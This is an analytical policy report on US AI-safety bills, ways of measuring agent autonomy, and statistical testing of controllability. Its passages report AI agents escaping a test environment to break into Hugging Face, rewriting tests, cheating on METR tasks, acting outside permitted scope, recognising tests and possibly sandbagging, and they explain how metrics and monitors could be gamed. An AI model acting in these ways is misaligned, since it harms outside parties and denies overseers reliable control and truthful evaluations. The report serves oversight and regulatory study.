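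The training compute threshold is the clearest part of the bill. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so they can tell before training a model whether the rule will apply. But the threshold covers far more models than the fear of superintelligence would justify, such as a model trained with 10^25 operations that only translates documents and poses little risk of overthrowing the government.

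A pause on modifying models could also prevent repairs. If a model on sale turned out to help users break into computers, its developer would normally retrain it to refuse. A pause this broad needs an exception for such work. Without one, customers would have to keep using the flawed version or lose access to the model.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, so a president who opposed the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. A fixed end date would avoid that problem, but it might let development resume before any rules existed.

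After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment, much as in the Future of Life Institute's tier 3.

### Government testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal take a more cautious approach to the same fear. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

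- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

This definition addresses concerns about control better than one based on intelligence alone. A highly intelligent system that only answers single questions would not meet the first condition. The third condition is still speculative, since the words "potentially" and "plausibly" together give a regulator a lot of discretion.

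The vague definition does less harm here because no ban depends on it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department to estimate the likelihood of several kinds of "adverse AI incident", including loss of control and scheming. It defines scheming as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its capabilities. The department would also help Congress judge whether superintelligence is likely to arise and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

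A developer would have to take part and hand over a covered model's code, training data and parameters on request. It couldn't release the model without complying, and the bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The bill also sets no pass mark. If the department found that a model tried to disable its monitor in half of all trials, the developer would receive a formal report with recommendations. But once the developer had taken part, this bill wouldn't stop it from releasing the model. Congress could later use the evidence the department collects to set a threshold.

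That order is sensible if there is time for it. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme and 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Congress would then have to write and pass another law. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy secretary could propose a replacement for the compute threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This requirement would protect developers from sudden changes, but it would also leave a small model with a strong tendency to escape outside the programme until Congress acted.

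### What counts as a loss of control

Three of the bills use "loss of control" as a legal category but define it very differently. S. 2938 includes any case in which an AI system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". This definition covers both a chatbot that writes 210 words when its operator has set a limit of 200 and a system that copies itself to an outside server.

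In a testing programme, the breadth of this definition mainly affects the statistics. If testers record 1,000 losses of control and 950 are formatting errors, the total is useful only after someone grades the incidents by severity. If Congress later copied the definition into a ban, the ban would cover almost every language model.

The Kill Switch Act is narrower because it applies only when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own parameters.

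Even this definition can cover minor episodes. If a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The Act doesn't require any damage, so Homeland Security could in principle treat this as a "covered incident". But any order would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown over a rewritten test shouldn't survive a challenge.

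The Kill Switch Act counts three other events as covered incidents: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment by a model from a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The rule on interference isn't limited to acts by the AI system, so an employee who blocks a shutdown to protect sales could trigger it.

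The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but doesn't define it. The bill doesn't require anyone to be hurt, whereas California makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each additional day counts as a separate violation. Cautious lawyers would probably report every instance of a model rewriting a test, which could make the few important reports hard to find.

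### Orders before and after an incident

An actual loss of control is better evidence of danger than a test score, but by the time it happens the system may have done its damage. The Kill Switch Act allows this delay because Homeland Security can issue an order only if it determines that a covered incident "has occurred". The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says the power applies to a system that can cause catastrophic harm, which suggests an earlier trigger than the one in the bill.

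Concealment counts as an incident, which shortens the delay before the government can act. If a model hides a stolen password from its monitor, the government can act before the model uses the password. But the government has to find out first, and a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An agent that sends a command every minute could send 21,600 in that time (15 × 24 × 60). Only the company can react quickly enough, so the government's order is mainly useful against a company that won't act.

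A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary act before an incident by suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same figures for casualties and damage.

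The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, a risk that exists now qualifies even if the disaster is years away. A secretary could then suspend a model because it had a small but material chance of causing a disaster in five years. A judge might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could prevent the dispute by defining the term in days or weeks.

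Before ordering a suspension, the secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger left no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to make a written finding, state its factual basis, and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings.

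Judges couldn't review the provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for about six weeks with only the Commerce Department to hear the developer's objections. That would be expensive for the developer, but a long court case would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the procedure. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the current Kill Switch Act, a company could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was invalid. The sponsors would need to coordinate the two texts.

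The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That would probably displace much of what California and New York require. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

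### The Hugging Face attack under each bill

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment to carry it out, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk.

The attack would clearly count as a loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938. But the bill contains no duty to report incidents and no emergency power. Its ban on releasing models would not have applied either, because the ban covers only access outside the developer's custody and OpenAI was still testing these models. The programme might have revealed the danger if the department had tested the same models before the attack.

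The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack, although *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the two together. The Act excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test throughout. Homeland Security could answer that a test ends when the system leaves the controlled environment, because the Act defines red-teaming in those terms. But the Act does not define "other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the gap. Congress could close it by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

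The FRONTIER Act handles the case better because it has no testing exclusion for loss of control and covers internal use. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of knowing enough to believe an incident had occurred, though Sanders' office says the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A suspension would have been harder to justify, since the secretary would have had to find a material risk of a much larger disaster.

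The Sanders-Casar pause would have prevented the attack if it had started early enough and the models took more than 10^25 operations to train, because OpenAI couldn't have trained them. This is the best practical argument for the pause. The permanent rules would have helped less. They require approval before public deployment, which is too late to stop an attack during private testing, so the department would have had to notice the danger in the development plan or through its monitoring.

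### A missing off-switch

A requirement to maintain an off-switch avoids most of the problems of definition. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down. An inspector can check for these abilities before anything goes wrong, without deciding whether the model is intelligent or has goals.

The Act would apply only to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. Because the limit is in dollars, the number of operations needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU and California thresholds. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26, so a more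 capable model could fall below the limit. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct this then.

The revenue test is also narrower than California's. A company and its affiliates must together earn at least $500 million a year from the covered technology, and the company must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. The Act would not cover a developer that only uses a powerful model internally or only publishes it for download. The FRONTIER Act covers well-funded start-ups better, because its duties for large developers begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

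Companies can easily provide the required switch for hosted models because they already control the servers. The Act would therefore remove few existing products from the market and may change little. A switch on the company's servers can't stop a copy that the model, a thief or a customer has placed somewhere else.

The company also has to be willing to use the switch. Disobeying a federal order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. One with $40 billion in revenue takes in about $110 million a day and might prefer to pay for a while. The government could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

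Some customers would suffer from a shutdown. In version (a) of the insurer's claims agent, the handlers could go back to deciding claims from the files, but in version (c) the insurer may no longer employ anyone who can. A patient waiting for approval of urgent surgery would then depend on the insurer having a backup. The Act tells Homeland Security to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would often be better than switching everything off.

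The bill requires Homeland Security to issue the binding rule on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment, but gives it 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build the capability before seeing the government's advice on how it should work.

The Act also does not expressly require regular drills. It requires the government to verify compliance after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. Homeland Security could investigate earlier or require tests in its rule, and it should do so to find faulty switches before an emergency.

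### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The Trump administration's main objection is that heavy regulation would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reports. His executive order on AI also rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard. The Sanders-Casar bill would require this kind of licensing through its approval system.

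Some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries stop too. The sponsors reply that their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls. This only partly answers the objection, because the domestic pause would start before any international agreement was reached. If a Chinese developer carried on, Americans would be just as exposed to the most dangerous systems but have less control over them. The objection is much weaker if nobody could control superintelligence, because a country would then gain nothing by building it first.

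Casar also argues that companies in other industries don't get to set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. That is a good reply to people who favour voluntary commitments, but not to those who want binding rules and think a ban goes too far.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, takes roughly that position. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. His group supports the Kill Switch Act. Sanders, accused of alarmism, says he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". His response makes sense if the danger is near and a pause would do little harm. Critics who doubt either point will want better evidence that the systems covered by the pause are close to escaping control.

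The less drastic bills have better political prospects. Republicans sponsor or co-sponsor three of the four, and ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act say that control systems help people trust a technology, much as brakes allow a car to go fast. The competitiveness objection is weak against an off-switch on servers a company already controls. It is stronger against letting the federal government order its use, because a business that builds products on an American model has to consider that Washington could have the model switched off.

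## Measuring autonomy

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU's AI Act both use autonomy as a criterion, but neither specifies how to measure it, so a regulator would have to find a method.

Researchers and developers use or propose several measures of autonomy: how hard a task a model can complete alone, what an agent's code lets it do without asking for approval, how often people step in during real work, and how little help an agent needs to succeed. Before putting any of these into a rule, a regulator would want to know whether its own staff could repeat the measurement and whether a developer could score low on purpose to stay out of a stricter regulatory class.

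### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it in 2025. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt a set of tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of some tasks instead.
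2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as much as going from four to eight. The formula can be written as:

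chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on its original suite of 170 tasks. A second point on the curve determines b. If the model succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks, its odds of success are 4 to 1, so (289/27)^b = 4 and b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Its chance of completing an eight-hour task is then 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.58), or about 43%.

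The same curve gives a different horizon for every success rate.

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6 hours |
| 50% | 4.8 hours |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

If a law put models with a time horizon of at least two hours in a stricter class, this model would qualify when its horizon is measured at a 50% success rate but fall far short at 80%. If the threshold were eight hours, the top of the range Anthropic once used as a checkpoint, the model would qualify at 40% but not at 50%. A legislature therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours.

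The right success rate depends on what the law is meant to prevent. If the worry is a criminal using the model to break into computer networks, a 43% chance is plenty for someone who can keep trying, since at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But an insurer's customers need the claims agent to be right nearly every time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The seven seconds in the table is only what the formula implies.

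Repeated attempts help less if a model can never do some of the tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a regulator worried about misuse, a list of the tasks the model never fails may be more useful than the average.

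### Why one model can have several horizons

METR's confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or from under two hours to about 21 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, which produced an estimate of 320 minutes and a narrower interval of 170 to 729 minutes. An eight-hour legal threshold would still fall within that interval, so a developer and a regulator could classify the model differently without either making a mistake.

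METR's new task suite also raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. If a law had set its threshold at three hours, this change alone would have moved GPT-5 into the stricter class. A law could avoid this by fixing the list of tasks, but those tasks would soon be too easy.

Long tasks are the hardest to add. The larger suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR regards measurements on this suite above 16 hours as unreliable.

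Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute point assumed in the example falls within this flat range. If a model does almost as well on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, a small improvement could move its horizon most of the way across the range, so a legal threshold set there would be easy to cross by accident.

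In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

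| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these values robust. Under its standard method, a model that cheats more can get a lower time horizon. That makes sense in a test of skill, but in a law on controllability it could let a model stay below the threshold by breaking the rules. A regulator should record cheating separately and treat it as evidence about how well people can control the model.

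METR has since tried to extend the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its newer evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and described capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they need human judges, who may disagree. A regulator would find these scores harder to defend in court than a count of programs that run correctly.

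### What a time horizon leaves out

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unsupervised for four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't add up separate tasks. If version (c) of the claims agent decides 10,000 claims that would each take a handler 15 minutes, it does 2,500 hours of a handler's work without anyone checking it, but under METR's definition, it has done a 15-minute task 10,000 times. Its horizon would be the same in version (a), in which a handler checks every draft.

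METR publishes its data and analysis code, so a regulator could recalculate the published time horizons. Testing a new model is harder because METR keeps some tasks private so that developers can't train on them. An evaluation also typically takes at least one or two weeks, and the regulator would need access to the model, preferably before release.

A developer that wanted a low score could supply poor agent software or limit how much text the model may generate. METR guards against both by adjusting the software on a separate set of tasks and checking that the model could generate enough text to do the work. Omitting a subject from training would be harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic's reluctance to train on cybersecurity may explain one model's weak results on tasks of two to four hours. This is speculation, but the suite has few long tasks,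 so a gap in one subject could lower the time horizon of a model that is very capable in others.

The model itself might also deliberately underperform if it recognises the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Unlike METR, a regulator could make it an offence to answer such a checklist falsely.

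METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those based on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law that used METR's method would therefore have to give the evaluator a right to publish, or at least to report to the regulator.

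### Inspecting an agent's code

Versions (a) and (c) of the claims agent have the same time horizon, but their code differs. Cihon and colleagues developed a way to score an agent's autonomy from its code without running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during a test. They score two attributes of impact (the agent's possible actions and its environment) and three attributes of oversight, each on three levels.

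Three researchers used this method to rate ten applications built with the AutoGen framework:

| Attribute | Least autonomous level | Most autonomous level | Applications at the most autonomous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host machine | 7 |
| Orchestration of agents | Fixed in advance | No set end | 3 |
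| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 |

The applications included AutoGen Studio and Composio, which people use to build many kinds of agent, and more specialised tools for developing software and answering questions from data. The specialised tools were generally more restricted. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, although Composio consistently ran code outside the protected environment that AutoGen provides by default. Regulating a framework's defaults might therefore affect many agents at once, even if some developers override them.

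Cihon and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Overall agreement was 0.64, which they call substantial. But it was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings. A regulator would probably care most about actions, since they determine what an agent can damage.

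The ratings for human involvement are also uneven. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent consults a person while the others work without one. Yet GraphRAG is rated at the least autonomous level and Dream Team at the most autonomous. The person may matter more in GraphRAG, but a developer whose legal duties depended on the rating would want a clearer reason. The method also does not specify whether an agent that asks once after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every click.

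Code inspection mainly shows what a system is permitted to do. If the insurer removed the handler from the claims agent, the score for human involvement would rise, but the other four scores could stay the same. A regulator should therefore look at each attribute separately.

Anyone can repeat an inspection of open-source software, but for a private agent the regulator needs the code and the settings the customer uses. A developer can also easily lower an agent's autonomy score by changing its settings. For example, a developer can set AutoGen to consult a person after every step but add an automatic reply, so that the agent continues after a delay if nobody answers. The setting for human involvement then indicates the lowest level of autonomy, even if no one is there. A careful inspector would check for automatic replies, but would still miss a person who approves the agent's drafts without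 reading them.

### Counting how often people step in

Records of an agent's work can show how much autonomy it exercises in practice. One measure is the human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent list in two forms: the share of tasks in which a supervisor steps in, and the number of interventions divided by the number of steps. Suppose a claims agent handles 100 claims in ten steps each, and a handler corrects ten of the claims three times each. The intervention rate is 10% in the first form and 3% in the second, so a rule that sets a limit of 5% has to specify which form it uses.

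Anthropic's figures for its own staff use a third unit, interventions per session, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 with Claude Code. The change in autonomy depends on how long the sessions were. If sessions had grown from 50 steps to 100, the rate per step would have fallen from 10.8% to 3.3%, a much larger drop than in the published figures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours.

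Fitting the time-horizon formula to the October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Four months earlier, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated their lengths, but the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from similar data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the overstatement is growing.

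Much of the difference arises because METR's tasks, by METR's account, are self-contained and have clear measures of success, while real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon poorly predicts how much of a laboratory's work an agent can take over. It may still be a reasonable measure of the danger from misuse, because a criminal can choose tasks that suit the model, while a laboratory has to do whatever its research requires.

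Even within one company, success rates vary widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company could lower its overall rate by giving agents more work they are bad at, without restricting them. It could also record routine approvals as human help. OpenAI collected and analysed these figures itself, so a regulator couldn't reproduce them without the task records.

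METR's review of Anthropic shows how much access an outside check needs. METR examined the company's data on training, computing and unreleased models between August and October 2026 and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain.

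AI can speed up research without becoming more autonomous. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress. If an assistant halves the time each experiment takes, but a researcher still chooses and checks every one, the laboratory's pace might double without any loss of human involvement. A company could therefore cross the thresholds developers set for faster AI research even if its models do very little alone.

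Staff opinion would be a particularly weak basis for a rule. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because people had put little effort into them and partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers could demand that evidence and keep it confidential. But even METR and Anthropic's own researchers found several plausible interpretations for much of it, so access wouldn't settle every dispute.

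### The least help an agent needs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation", which tests the agent together with a user. Feng and colleagues think code inspection is a useful first check but misses how the agent and its user interact. The aim is to find the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate.

The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it gets level 5. Otherwise, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. If the agent still fails, the user also gives advice and becomes more involved in further rounds until the agent passes. The user records the help given, which determines the agent's level. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect and work up or down.

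As with time horizons, the success rate the regulator chooses can decide the legal class. Suppose the claims agent gets 88% of test claims right alone, 93% with a handler's approvals, and 97% with advice as well. It is at level 3 if the pass mark is 95%, level 4 if it is 90%, and level 5 if it is 85%.

The result mixes capability with permission. An agent that needs approvals because it makes mistakes could get level 4, and so could one whose developer has programmed it to stop before every payment. More worryingly, a poor agent that never asks for anything would fail the first round. If it also has no way to take advice, it may never reach the pass mark, so the test would give it no level. The insurer could still let it decide claims alone, which would put customers in more danger than using an agent that earned level 5.

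A regulator could repeat the test with the same tasks, pass mark and instructions for the user. Feng and colleagues suggest that another AI agent could play the user, which would give more consistent help than a different person each time. But an AI user may spot mistakes that a tired handler would miss, or accept ones that a doctor would catch. The method is an early proposal without published trial results, so nobody yet knows how much the choice of user affects the measured level of autonomy.

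A developer could lower an agent's autonomy score by making it ask for help it doesn't need. If the agent stops for approval during the test, it can't reach level 5, however capable it is. This does no harm if the agent also stops for real customers. The regulator would have to compare the agent's behavior in the test with logs from actual use, and check that no update or customer setting has since removed the stops.

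## Testing whether a system can be controlled

A more autonomous agent can be easier to stop than a less autonomous one, so a law that makes controllability a condition for using a system needs a test of controllability that is separate from measures of autonomy. Testers can find a failure fairly easily, but they have trouble showing that failures are rare.

### What a test has to show

Suppose version (c) of the insurer's claims agent starts refusing urgent surgery by mistake. To limit the damage, the insurer needs the agent to stop when told. The agent must also have stayed within its authorised scope, so that it hasn't changed a hospital's records as well. It must accept a correction and not go back to the old rule on the next claim. Somebody must also notice the problem in time to help the patients.

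Stopping is the easiest of these to test, because an operator can make it depend on the servers instead of the model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how OpenAI does this in its research. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it must get permission from a central service called Control Room, and permission is denied if someone has stopped the task. OpenAI says a stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the servers store permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models can't run until it is working again. An inspector could check all this by sending stop commands at random moments, timing how long they take to work, and then switching Control Room off.

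Before anyone can test whether an agent stays within its permitted scope, someone has to write that scope down. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents live internet access while they attacked a simulated network. The instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI. Some agents acted on systems outside the simulation. AISI treated these actions as unsanctioned, but a developer facing a fine for them could argue that nobody had forbidden them.

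Three US agencies have a definition that would cover such a case. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they published guidance in October 2026 on a "control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Including implicit limits is sensible, since nobody can list everything an agent mustn't do, but it also means two testers may count different numbers of incidents in the same log.

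A test of whether a system accepts correction has to continue for some time after the correction. If a handler tells the claims agent to pass every handwritten referral to a person, its next answer is little evidence that it will keep doing so. The tester should check the next few hundred referrals, including some that arrive after the agent has restarted or handed work to another agent.

Whether the overseer notices in time depends on the sum of several delays. AISI reports that it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert in the July incident, but that hour doesn't include the time between the agents' first out-of-scope action and the alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That wait is about fifty times as long as Control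 Room's 35 seconds, so a faster switch would save little time unless people also decided faster. A realistic test would plant a violation without warning the overseer and measure the time from the violation until the agent stops. The bills that require an off-switch deal mainly with the last part of that delay.

### How many clean trials a regulator needs

If an agent obeys 300 stop commands out of 300, its failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

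(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works when p is small. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to support the same bound.

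Even a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 actions may be too lenient. At that rate, an insurer whose agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a day could have a failure every day.

Testing a stop command takes seconds, but an agent may not leave its scope until many hours into a difficult task. In a hacking test that AISI published in December, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and a solution cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those figures, 30,000 control tests of similar length would cost about $13 million and take 53 days with 1,000 running at once. A large developer could afford this for a major release, but a regulator could hardly do it for every update.

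When *Driving to Safety* (2016) was written, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in it that a carmaker would have to drive its automated cars 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and that version of the software would be out of use by then.

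The result may not carry over to the next model either. AISI's hacking test used a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control of the network in any run, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching, so the test doesn't show that these models could take over any company's network. But if a developer had used Sol's failures as evidence that such a network could contain its agents, it would have needed new evidence for the next model.

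Testers can learn more from each trial by counting near misses, because attempts to misbehave should be more common than successes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that a developer should record an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts to misbehave, even if a safeguard prevents it. Intentions are harder to record than attempts because testers have to infer them, whereas they can see a blocked action in a log.

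### When a model recognises the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand variations on the same ten situations violate that assumption, as do varied tests that the model can tell apart from real work.

Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of them. Of 30,000 clean trials, only the 1,500 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves with real customers, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the agent recognises, and running more of the same kind won't reveal it.

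OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. AISI considered the models' awareness that they were in a simulation the main limitation of its September results on GPT-6 Astra.

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better because it may be under observation, or worse because it treats the people and companies in the simulation as unreal. A high failure rate in a simulation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rate outside it is at least as high.

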